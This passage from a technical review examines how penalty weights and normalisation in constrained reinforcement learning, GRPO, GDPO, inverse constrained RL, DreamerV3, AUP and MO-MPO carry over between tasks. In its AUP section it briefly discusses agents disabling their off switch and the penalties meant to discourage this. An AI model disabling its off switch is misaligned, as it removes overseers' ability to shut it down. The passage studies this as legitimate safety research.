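Li and colleagues also point out that if all the answers in a group are correct, those longer than average receive negative advantages however small the penalty is, so training discourages some correct answers. Their method discards such groups, which removes the case where the weight cancels completely. With a safety penalty, discarding these groups would also remove prompts on which the model answers correctly but sometimes breaks a rule.

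The same cancellation occurs when every attempt fails. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based game. The agents earned 10 for completing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, many groups contained only failed attempts, so the bonus supplied most of the variation in reward. With bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7 to 9, with no trend. All three runs collapsed, ending with a success rate of 1% or less. In the original collapsing runs, the agents predicted their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

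Wang's result concerns a bonus, but the algebra also applies to a penalty. All the agents, including those trained without the bonus, lost 0.1 for each invalid action. When that penalty accounts for most of the reward variation in a group, GRPO enlarges it too. The agents without the bonus never collapsed, so a penalty doesn't always do harm when its size cancels out.

### Leaving out the division

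One remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the all-correct group then become λ/4 and −3λ/4, so a weight of 0.01 again has a hundredth of the effect of a weight of 1. In Wang's experiments, this change alone restored the success rate to that of agents without the bonus.

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards worked less well in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to use software tools. The model earned up to 3 points for a correct tool call, lost up to 3 for a bad one, and earned 1 for using the required format. Without the division, it learned to make correct calls about as well as under ordinary GRPO but never learned the format. In the final test, 0% of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. The division may have helped by enlarging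 the format reward in groups where the calls were equally good. Without it, each reward's influence depends on its numerical size, which helps only if the designer chose those sizes well.

Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so a small penalty stays small even when all the responses are correct. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that training with fractional rewards kept improving with this method, although dividing by each group's own standard deviation gave better results with a two-billion-parameter model.

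### Standardising reward and cost separately

Liu and colleagues instead proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which standardises each reward within its group, multiplies it by its weight and then adds the results. A final step standardises these sums across the whole batch. If the cost is one of the components, the advantage before the final step is:

A = Z_R − λZ_C.

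In the all-correct group, Z_R is zero because the reward doesn't vary, and λ no longer cancels. At λ = 0.01, a violation lowers the advantage by 0.023 in that group and by 0.020 in the mixed group. The final step divides both by the same number, so λ has a similar effect in the two groups.

GDPO's original purpose was to preserve differences between responses that joint standardisation hides. Suppose one of two responses to a prompt meets two goals and the other meets neither. GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the better response met only one goal, whereas GDPO gives them larger advantages. In maths training with a limit of 4,000 tokens, a small model reached 29.4% accuracy on competition problems with GDPO, compared with 23.1% with GRPO, and the share of answers over the limit was 6.5% rather than 10.8%.

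Other researchers have used GDPO where rewards vary by very different amounts. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines two rewards for an image generator, one for following the prompt and one for matching people's preferences. It describes the weight in an ordinary sum as "extremely hard to tune" because the reward that varies most dominates the total. With GDPO, the two scores rose by 10.5% and 3.5%.

Even with separate standardisation, the weights are not fully reliable. Liu and colleagues kept the weight for correct maths answers at 1 and lowered the weight for staying within the length limit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long answers to competition problems moved by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length goal being much easier, so the model optimises for it first at almost any weight.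 When they rewarded staying within the limit only for correct answers, over-long answers increased steadily as the weight fell.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, reports four failed attempts with GDPO. One run with five reward components failed, another was unstable, and a third ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything. The fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. The report attributes the five-component failure to standardising each component separately, which it says diluted the signal for correctness. This is plausible, since standardising gives every component the same spread and removes any emphasis that came from its size. But the logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself because of the crashes and memory errors.

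To benefit from separate normalization, a penalty also needs its own reward component. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train a model to turn music files into program code. One reward was for reproducing the music and another was for readable code, but a program that fails to run receives the same negative number in place of both. Suppose three working programs earn 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for readability, and a fourth fails. Lowering the failed program's reward from −1 to −10 barely changes its advantage, which stays at about −1.7, but shrinks the advantage gap between the best and worst working programs from 0.27 to 0.04. With a harsher penalty for failure, the model would therefore learn less about readability without being discouraged much more from failing.

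### Why rare violations count for more

With separate standardisation, the penalty's effect also changes during training. Before the final batch step, each violation lowers a response's advantage by λ/σ_C, which grows as violations become rare because σ_C falls. The table shows this effect in groups of 16 responses, where each response either contains a violation or doesn't.

| Responses with a violation | σ_C | Effect of each violation |
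|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 2.0λ |
| 4 of 16 | 0.43 | 2.3λ |
| 2 of 16 | 0.33 | 3.0λ |
| 1 of 16 | 0.24 | 4.1λ |

As violations fall from half of all responses to one in 16, each one counts about twice as much. A violation can count for even more in a larger group, such as 8.1λ for a single violation in 64 responses. The total pressure on the policy still falls because there are fewer violations to discourage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that for scores of 0 and 1, the strength of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. That strength roughly halves from the first row of the table to the last. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would fall to about a quarter.

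Separate standardisation gives the cost a weight of λσ_R/σ_C in the original units, so the weight also depends on the spread of the task reward. If half of 16 responses are correct and one contains a violation, the weight is about 2.1λ. If 15 are correct and half contain violations, it is about 0.48λ. The trade-off shifts during training, depending on whether the model learns faster to solve the task or to avoid violations. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate standardisation does not exactly preserve the original penalised objective, but they prefer it because it makes training more stable and the multipliers more effective.

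This drift can be more extreme when costs are continuous. The length penalty that Li and colleagues tested divides each answer's distance from the group's average length by the group's standard deviation. On easy prompts, the answers become almost equally long, so a one-token difference can count as a large deviation. Li and colleagues blame this for the model's tendency to cut its reasoning too short on easy problems while its answers to hard ones stay long. A torque penalty could likewise punish trivial differences once all of a robot's movements are nearly alike. Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

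### Rising returns

Even without normalisation, a fixed weight can have different effects over time, because the agent earns more as it learns. Suppose the delivery robot at first completes only a fraction q of its deliveries, whichever route it takes, but touches hazards as often as before. The three routes then earn 10q, 8q and 5q on average. At λ = 1, the middle route beats the slow one only when q is above 1/3. With q = 0.2, the fast, middle and slow routes score −2, 0.6 and 1, so the robot has an incentive to practise the slow route. It will switch to the middle route later if its skill carries over to the other routes, but it may never switch if it improves only on the route it practises.

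Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2018 that under a large fixed penalty, an agent may at first ignore the reward, learn only to satisfy the constraint, and quickly settle on a poor policy. They offered this as a plausible explanation for why fixed penalties lead to poor solutions, but did not test it separately.

Later in training, the same weight can become too weak. If the robot learns to carry two parcels per trip, its rewards double while its contacts stay the same. At λ = 1, the robot then prefers the fast route. Stooke and colleagues described this drift in 2020. They added that even a multiplier starting at the best weight λ* may have to move away from it, because each update only partly improves the policy.

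Both arguments came before GRPO, where the drift can go in the opposite direction. With unprocessed rewards, a more capable agent earns more, so a fixed penalty matters less. But a more capable model also produces more groups in which every response is correct, and under joint standardisation even a very small penalty has its full effect in those groups. A designer can track the change by recording the standard deviations of reward, cost and penalised score in each group and calculating the effective weight from them. Wang's runs recorded only batch averages, so there is no direct measure of how much of the variation came from the bonus.

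## When the task changes

If a new task only multiplies every reward by a known factor, the designer can multiply the penalty weight by the same factor. Most new tasks differ in other ways. They may reward one kind of behaviour more than before, or keep the rewards the same but change how often accidents happen. A weight tuned on the old task can fail in either case.

### Changed rewards and doubled hazards

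Suppose customers start paying extra for quick deliveries, so the delivery robot's fast route earns 14 instead of 10. Or suppose the robot earns the original rewards but every route has twice as many hazards, so the fast, middle and slow routes involve eight, two and zero contacts. The table shows the scores at the tuned weight of λ = 1.

| | Original task | Fast route pays 14 | Twice the hazards |
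|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Middle route | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Slow route | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best route at λ = 1 | Middle | Fast | Middle |
| Contacts per trip at λ = 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Weights that give the middle route | 0.67 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 0.33 to 1.5 |
| Best policy with a budget of one contact | Middle | Middle | Middle and slow, half the trips each |

When the fast route's reward is 14, the robot switches to it and touches a hazard four times per trip instead of once. Raising the weight by 40%, in line with the increase in the fast route's reward, isn't enough. At λ = 1.4 the fast route still scores 8.4, against 6.6 for the middle route. The designer needs a weight above 2, and has to know the rewards of both routes to find that number. If the fast route's reward were more than 17, no weight would make the robot choose the middle route, because the weight would have to be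 above 3 to beat the fast route and below 3 to beat the slow one.

When the hazards double, the middle route still has the highest score, so the robot keeps taking it and makes two contacts per trip. To average one contact again, it would have to take the slow route on half its trips, for an expected return of 6.5. The best weight is then 1.5, where the middle and slow routes tie, but a fixed weight cannot make the robot divide its trips evenly between them.

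Doubling the number of real hazards gives the training algorithm the same numbers as doubling the cost units, but the designer should respond differently. After the units double, the designer should halve the weight and double the budget to keep the original behaviour. With twice as many real hazards, halving the weight would also keep the robot on the middle route, but the robot would still make two real contacts per trip. The budget should stay at one.

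Whether the fixed weight is wrong depends on what it represents. If each contact causes damage equivalent to one unit of reward, the robot is right to take the fast route at 14, because it earns six more units than on the middle route and causes three more units of damage. A budget of one contact would then lose three units per trip. But the designer in this example chose λ = 1 because it gave one contact per trip in trial runs, and it doesn't do that in either new task. No single weight gives the best policy within the one-contact budget in all three tasks, because the higher-reward task needs a weight between 2 and 3 and the more hazardous one needs 1.5. A weight of 2.5 would keep the robot within budget in every task, but in the more hazardous one the robot would always take the slow route and earn 5 instead of 6.5. Budgets can also cause problems in new tasks, for example when no policy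 can meet them.

### How large a penalty must be to prevent failure

Designers sometimes attach one large penalty to an event they want to rule out, such as a robot falling off a ledge. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out how large such a penalty has to be. They consider an agent with predictable dynamics that must never enter certain failure states. In some other states, failure is already unavoidable, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. If there is a limit to how long the agent can put off failure from such states, a finite threshold p* exists. With any penalty above p*, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much as the best safe policy.

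One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. The robot loses one unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, where it earns zero, but it gains one unit per second while falling off the near edge. The rewards therefore tempt it to fall. Suppose it needs five seconds to cross the shelf, and a reward t seconds in the future counts e^(−t) times as much as an immediate one. For a robot at the edge, crossing the shelf is worth −0.99. A one-second fall is worth 0.63, and the penalty at the end of it counts for 0.37 of its size. The robot stays on the shelf only if

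0.63 − 0.37p < −0.99,

which gives a threshold of about 4.4.

If the fall lasts three seconds, the threshold rises to about 39, because the robot collects more reward on the way down and discounts the crash more heavily. For a one-second fall, the threshold is about 27 if the robot discounts the future four times as fast, even though the crash is equally bad in all these cases. Looking very far ahead can also raise the threshold, because the robot counts more of the negative reward for staying on the shelf. Massiani and colleagues suggest that when one failure leads to another, designers should penalise the first. Here that would mean penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf instead of when it hits the ground.

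The threshold also depends on how the designer writes the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned 1 for reaching its equilibrium point and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. They then rewarded it for being near the right position at any speed, which is easier to learn from. The smallest sufficient penalty rose to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to save itself still collected reward as it passed through. A third reward function subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use. The penalty then had to be at least 136, because the satellite now lost reward in some safe states. The satellite's dynamics, failure states and discount factor were the same throughout. The formula for p* is linear in the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the threshold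 by ten.

In theory, a designer can avoid this tuning by choosing a very large penalty. A penalty of 1,000 would make the satellite safe under all three reward functions, and the proof implies that it would still earn as much reward as the best safe policy. At λ = 4, the delivery robot also takes the slow route in the original task and both changed versions, which is the right choice if it must never touch a hazard.

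If the designer would accept one contact per trip, however, the slow route gives up reward unnecessarily. Massiani and colleagues show that their result does not extend to limits above zero. Even at the best penalty, some optimal policies may break the limit and others may be needlessly cautious, for the same reason that the robot's routes can tie. The proof also assumes that the agent finds an exactly optimal policy. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for neural networks, and warn that a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, so the designer still has to estimate it for each task.

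### Two fixed weights on six robots

In 2018, Tessler and colleagues ran an early test of how well one penalty weight carries over between tasks. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, a limit meant to prolong motor life. Each robot trained for a million steps, either with a fixed torque penalty or with RCPO, their algorithm that adjusts the penalty weight during training.

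| Robot | Torque at λ = 0.1 | Reward at λ = 0.1 | Torque at λ = 100 | Reward at λ = 100 | Torque with RCPO | Reward with RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 2.4% | 11.7 | 24% | 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 13.6% | 823.5 | 17.8% | 266.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 14.3% | 329.4 | 26% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,151.8 | 30.5% | 119.4 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.87% | −0.4 | 13.9% | −2.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
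| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 16.7% | 957.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

At λ = 0.1, four robots stayed within the limit, and Swimmer and Humanoid exceeded it. Even the robots that complied lost very different amounts of reward. Ant kept 77% of the reward it earned with no penalty, whereas HalfCheetah's reward fell from 2,989.5 to −0.4. At λ = 100, only Humanoid exceeded the limit, but every robot earned less than at λ = 0.1.

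RCPO came closer to the torque limit on most robots but slightly exceeded it on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. It most clearly helped on HalfCheetah, where it achieved a reward of over 1,500 with slightly too much torque, while both fixed weights achieved no reward. It failed most clearly on Walker2d, which already met the limit without any penalty, using 24.6% torque for a reward of 3,364.1. RCPO reduced that reward to less than a fifth and ended with torque just over the limit.

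The table is weaker evidence about the best weights than it appears. Raising the weight cannot make the best policy use more torque, yet Humanoid used more at λ = 100 than with no penalty (30.5% against 28.6%), so some of these agents had evidently not found the best policy for their weight. The tested weights are also far apart. The next one below 0.1 was 0.00001, at which all six robots exceeded the limit, so a value between the two could have suited several of them.

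Tessler and colleagues conclude that robots with higher rewards need larger weights, but their figures only partly fit this. Swimmer earned the least without a penalty (94.4) and still broke the limit at λ = 0.1, while Walker2d and HalfCheetah earned around 3,000 and met it. The best weight depends on the slope of the trade-off curve at the limit rather than on the total reward, and that slope can be steep or shallow whether a robot earns a little or a lot.

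### Best weights in four navigation tasks

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, October 2025) reports a much finer search. The researchers trained agents with 25 fixed weights on each of four tasks, called Circle, Goal, Button and Push. All four use the same simple robot, which turns and drives on flat ground. Each weight had ten random seeds per task, for a total of 1,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. For every weight, the researchers plotted the average return and cost over the last 5% of training. They took the best weight to be the one at which the cost curve crossed the limit of 25.

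The best weight differed in all four tasks. It rose with difficulty from Circle to Goal to Button, then dropped for Push, the hardest task. The ranges the researchers searched roughly show the differences: up to 2 for Circle, 3 for Push, 7.5 for Goal and 8 for Button. Above the best weight, returns fell, so only weights close to it met the limit and still earned a high return. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the plots offer no general rule for choosing a weight in a new task.

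This sensitivity may arise partly because Spoor and colleagues found an almost straight-line relationship between return and cost in every task. As with the delivery robot's nearly straight curve, a small error in the weight can then have a large effect, although real training smooths out the jumps. Spoor and colleagues do not know whether the straight lines come from how these particular tasks define reward and cost.

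The main caveat is that Spoor and colleagues did not put the four tasks' rewards on a common scale. If Button's rewards are larger than Circle's, its best weight should be larger too, even if the two tasks involve the same trade-off. The experiment cannot separate this effect from real differences between the tasks, so they propose repeating it with an algorithm that is unaffected by reward scale. The drop for Push may also partly reflect unfinished training, since its learning curves had not fully levelled off. All four tasks involve avoiding collisions, so comparing less similar tasks, such as navigation and walking, might show larger differences.

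A weight taken from Circle would be wrong for Button whatever the cause, but the cause affects how a designer can fix it. Rescaling the rewards can correct a difference in scale but not a difference in the shape of the trade-off. The delivery task with the higher reward differs in shape, because its workable weights run from 2 to 3 instead of from 2/3 to 3. Rescaling can't produce that change because it multiplies both limits by the same factor.

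### Penalties learned from demonstrations

Sometimes the designer cannwrite down a cost function. Drivers merging onto a motorway keep a safe distance, for example, but the right distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. An algorithm can instead learn from an expert's demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, so whatever the expert avoids receives a lower reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning treats the task reward as known and searches for constraints that explain why the expert passed up higher rewards.

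Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a shortest-path problem to show how constraints and penalties give different results in a new environment. The shortest path earns 10 but goes through a state that the expert avoids by always taking the second shortest path, which earns 9. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state, or by adding a penalty of 1 + η for entering it, where η is any positive number. The penalty lowers the shortest path's score to 9 − η, so both explanations reproduce the expert's choice.

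In the new environment, the shortest path through the forbidden state still earns 10, but the alternative earns only 9 − 2η. An agent that must not enter the forbidden state takes the alternative. An agent with the learned penalty scores 9 − η on the shortest path and 9 − 2η on the alternative, so it goes through the forbidden state. If η is 0.5, these scores are 8.5 and 8.

The example depends on the learner choosing a small η. The demonstrations imply only that the penalty is greater than 1, so a penalty of 6 would fit them just as well. With that penalty, the agent would keep avoiding the state until the alternative earned less than 4. A large enough penalty works like a ban, as in the proof by Massiani and colleagues, but demonstrations from one task do not show how large it must be for the next.

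A large penalty does not help if the expert accepts some risk. Suppose an expert operating the delivery robot keeps to an average of one contact per trip. In the original task, the expert takes the middle route, which fits any weight between 2/3 and 3. If the expert still takes it when the fast route's reward is 14, the range narrows to between 2 and 3. With twice the hazards, however, the expert divides the trips between the middle and slow routes, which fits only a weight of 1.5. A limit of one contact per trip on average explains all three sets of demonstrations, but no fixed weight does.

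*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the problem more generally. It shows that a learner that ignores the constraints can recover a modified reward, r − λ*c in the notation used here, which already includes the multiplier. Maximising this reward reproduces the expert's behaviour in the original environment if the objective includes a term, such as an entropy bonus, that makes the best policy unique. But λ* reflects the trade-off in the original environment, so the modified reward can fail when the constraints change. The paper also proves that if the reward function can take any form, the learned reward does not reliably carry over even to slightly different dynamics combined with arbitrary constraints. With suitable limits on the reward function, the learner can identify the expert's true reward exactly.

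Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that learning the combined reward first and then extracting the cost from it requires knowing λ*, and that finding λ* amounts to solving the original constrained problem. They consider this approach worth studying but not obviously easier than learning the constraint directly.

The case for learning a penalty is strongest when the task stays the same. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the search for constraints to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a summary of this work, states that the two problems are equivalent for a broad class of constraints. The simpler method matched or beat methods that solve a constrained problem at every round of learning. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical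 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also study whether a standard reward-learning algorithm can account for the constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues agree that the simplification makes training more stable, but say it makes the learned constraints harder to generalise.

### Moving learned constraints to new robots and objects

Anwar, Malik and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on simulated robots in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A four-legged robot called Ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point but was not allowed to go more than three units backwards, which was the easier direction. The researchers' algorithm learned this restriction from demonstrations, as did a baseline that adds a learned penalty term to the known reward. Both performed about as well as the expert in the original task.

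The researchers then applied what each method had learned to two other robots, an Ant with two legs disabled and a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Agents using the new algorithm's constraint again reached the expert's level. Agents using the baseline's learned function never broke the rule, but they earned less than agents trained with no knowledge of the rule, even though breaking it ended an episode early. Anwar and colleagues infer that the baseline had ruled out too many harmless states and actions.

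This is the opposite of the shortest-path example, where the learned penalty is too weak. For the transfer, Anwar and colleagues enforced every learned function with the same Lagrangian method, so all the agents had an adjustable multiplier and the comparison does not directly test penalties against constraints. Another baseline, a classifier trained to tell the expert's behaviour from an ordinary agent's, failed in the same way. The agents differed in their learned cost functions, and adjusting the multiplier cannot repair a cost function that marks safe behaviour as unsafe.

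In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) looked at why a learned cost might not carry over to a new task. Their algorithm learns one overall reward from demonstrations and splits it into a task reward, which explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, and a remainder, which it treats as a constraint. In a new task, the designer supplies a new task reward and keeps the old cost function and threshold, while a Lagrangian method sets a new multiplier as the penalty weight.

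They tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The robot learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then faced 6,000 test cases with three types of object. Half the cases used start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half used random ones. The new algorithm succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. With two unfamiliar objects, its success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's, Anwar and colleagues' algorithm. That algorithm and two others did about equally well when the positions resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects.

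Jang and colleagues traced the difference to what the constraints contained. In a separate set of simple reaching tasks, they measured how closely each learned constraint followed the true task reward. The correlation was near zero for their own method and high for the others, which means the other constraints included part of the old task. Such a constraint can conflict with a new task much as an old penalty weight can. With the new method, the designer still has to choose by hand which features the task reward may depend on. A real robot arm that had learned with a bar also carried a T-shaped object.

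### Learned constraints and the demonstrator's abilities

Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the constraint in their shortest-path example as independent of both the rewards and the dynamics, meaning how the agent's actions change its situation. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that constraints learned from demonstrations usually do depend on the dynamics. If a driver must steer through a forest without hitting any trees, the true constraint covers only the places where the trees stand. But a careful driver also avoids any position from which the car can no longer miss a tree, so a learner cannot use the demonstrations to tell such positions apart from the trees. Qadri and colleagues prove that, with ideal data and an exact algorithm, the learned constraint covers every state from which a collision is unavoidable. Control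 engineers call this set a backward reachable tube. The same set determines the threshold in the shelf example, and its size depends on how well the car can brake and turn.

Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars and a round obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction more than twice as sharply as the other. They used the algorithm from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), which combines demonstrations from several tasks. For each car, they gave it about 200 combinations of start and goal. The agile car's learned constraint was close to the obstacle. The less agile car's constraint covered a larger area, much like the tube they had calculated separately. They attribute the imperfect match to gaps in the demonstrations.

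The consequences depend on the direction of the transfer. A constraint learned from a very agile car works for a clumsier one, because it marks only the obstacle and the clumsier car can still learn how early to brake. A constraint learned from a clumsy car makes an agile one keep too far away. A constraint learned from a moderately agile car also makes a clumsy one too cautious, because it covers an area larger than the obstacle and the clumsy car must leave extra room to avoid that area. In some cases, no policy can satisfy the transferred constraint. Qadri and colleagues derived these results mathematically and did not train agents for each case.

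All these errors are on the side of caution. If the algorithm has learned the tube exactly, the forbidden area always includes the real obstacle, so an agent that obeys the constraint cannot hit it. An old penalty weight does not give this protection, as the delivery robot's switch to the fast route shows. But excess caution has drawbacks, and a constraint learned from too few demonstrations can miss real dangers. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* gives conditions under which a learned constraint guarantees safety on unseen tasks, but its analysis does not account for errors from limited data.

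The objection from Qadri and colleagues therefore concerns changes in the dynamics. If only the task reward changes and the robot stays the same, the doomed states don't change and the learned constraint remains correct. For transfer between different robots, they propose collecting demonstrations from several robots, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints rule out. A position where a slow car cannot avoid crashing but an agile one can would no longer be forbidden, so the forbidden area would match the real obstacle more closely. They have not yet tested this.

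## Penalty weights built to be independent of scale

A penalty weight normally has units, such as reward per collision, so it must change whenever those units do. A designer can avoid this by dividing the reward, the cost or both by a reference amount from the same task. For example, the designer could set the penalty for one hazard contact to a fifth of the difference in reward between the best and worst trips. The weight of one fifth would then stay the same whether the rewards were in dollars or cents. DreamerV3, attainable utility preservation and multi-objective MPO each use a version of this idea.

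### Dividing returns by their range

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined sequences of events. An entropy bonus encourages it to explore, and the bonus's coefficient would normally have to change with the reward scale. Hafner and colleagues wanted the same coefficient, 0.0003, to work in every task, so they scale the returns instead.

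For each batch of imagined returns, the algorithm calculates the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Using percentiles instead of the lowest and highest returns stops a few unusual episodes from setting the scale. It then updates S, a running estimate of this difference, by adding 99% of the old value to 1% of the new one. It divides the returns by S only when S is greater than 1.

Suppose S is 20 and an engineer multiplies every reward by 10. Once the running estimate catches up, S is 200, and the scaled returns and their balance with the bonus are the same as before. This does not hold for very small rewards. If S rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the algorithm leaves the returns unscaled in both cases, so the larger returns count ten times as much relative to the bonus. Hafner and colleagues accept this because when rewards are rare, a tiny range may be mostly noise, and dividing by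 it would magnify that noise until the agent stopped exploring. When they divided by a standard deviation or normalised advantages instead, they found no settings that worked across all domains.

With one configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft. On a benchmark that tests abilities separately, its gains were especially large in robustness to reward scale. When the researchers removed techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, return normalisation was among the most important, although each technique mattered only on some tasks.

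The technique was less useful in PPO. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, used it to scale the advantages instead of the returns. In Atari games, where the highest possible scores range from 10 to 89 million, it slightly improved results with raw rewards and slightly worsened them with clipped ones. They also had to slow the running estimate, keeping 99.5% of the old value in robot control tasks and 99.9% in Atari. This percentage was a new task-dependent setting, replacing the one that normalisation had removed. World-model agents such as *DyMoDreamer* (2025) still use the original method.

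DreamerV3's coefficient rewards randomness rather than penalizing unsafe behavior, and nobody is harmed if an agent explores somewhat more in one task than in another. Hafner and colleagues also considered holding average entropy at a fixed target, which resembles a cost budget. They rejected it because the agent explored too slowly when rewards were rare and performed less well when rewards were plentiful. With collisions, however, designers often do want a fixed level.

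Dividing returns by their own range is the part that carries over to safety, but it removes only the reward's units, not the cost's. SafeDreamer, a safety-focused version of DreamerV3, does not use a fixed cost coefficient. *FOSP* (2024) describes it as adding a cost prediction to the world model and using a Lagrangian method. In tests for *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), SafeDreamer had very few violations but earned much less reward and failed to learn some tasks at all.

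### Dividing a side-effect penalty by a reference penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) normalises the penalty instead of the reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed it to discourage side effects that the designer has not listed, such as breaking equipment. The agent has a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, it learns Q_i(s, a), the most reward it could still earn for that goal after taking action a in situation s. It then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

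PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on helps with almost any goal. The algorithm divides this penalty by a reference amount, SCALE, before applying the weight:

R_AUP = R − λ × PENALTY/SCALE.

SCALE can be the penalty for some mild action or, if all auxiliary rewards are positive, the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅).

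Suppose an agent that does nothing could earn 40 for one auxiliary goal and 60 for another, and pushing a crate into a corner changes these values to 10 and 65. The penalty is 30 + 5 = 35, SCALE is 40 + 60 = 100, and the agent loses 0.35λ. If all auxiliary rewards are ten times larger, the penalty is 350, SCALE is 1,000, and the agent still loses 0.35λ. However, the formula does not adjust for the size of the *task* reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if the task reward is ten times larger, λ must also be ten times larger to keep the same best policy.

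The tests of AUP used five small grid worlds, each with a different possible side effect, such as trapping a crate or bumping into a person. The task reward was 1 in every world, and the default penalty weight λ was 0.67. The version that planned with a perfect model of the environment avoided the side effect in all five worlds and completed the task wherever it could do so safely. A simpler version that learned without a model succeeded in four.

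The normalisation sets an upper limit on λ in these worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn any auxiliary reward. The penalty then equals SCALE, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, whatever its random auxiliary goals are. If the task reward were 10 instead of 1, the limit would be 10.

Even with this design, no single weight suited every task. The simpler version left its off switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at that weight it could not reach the goal in the other worlds that had one. Its one-step comparison made the penalty for disabling the switch too small, because disabling it one step earlier than necessary changes the auxiliary values very little. Dividing by SCALE cannot correct this, since the penalty misses most of the harm before it is scaled.

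### Limiting how far each objective moves the policy

In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) replace weights with limits on how far each objective can change the policy. Their algorithm, MO-MPO, extends maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) to multiple objectives. The designer sets a limit ε_k for each objective k, such as reward or avoiding cost.

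The algorithm first learns Q_k(s, a), the expected return for each objective separately. It then calculates, for each objective, the policy that would improve that objective the most without moving further than ε_k from the current policy π. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over situations. The solution has the form:

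q_k(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Q_k(s, a)/η_k).

Here η_k is a temperature that the algorithm calculates from ε_k. A lower temperature makes q_k favour the best actions more strongly. Finally, the algorithm trains a single new policy to match all the distributions q_k as closely as possible, while a separate limit restricts the total change in the policy.

If an engineer multiplies the rewards for one objective by 10, its values Q_k become ten times larger. The temperature η_k that just meets the same ε_k also becomes ten times larger, so Q_k/η_k and the resulting policy stay the same. The same is true of costs, so the policy MO-MPO produces doesn't depend on the units of either.

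Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested this in a problem with three actions and two objectives, using settings that favoured one objective, the other or neither. When they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, MO-MPO chose the same actions as before under all three settings. The weighted version switched to the first objective's best action, even with weights of 0.1 for that objective and 0.9 for the other.

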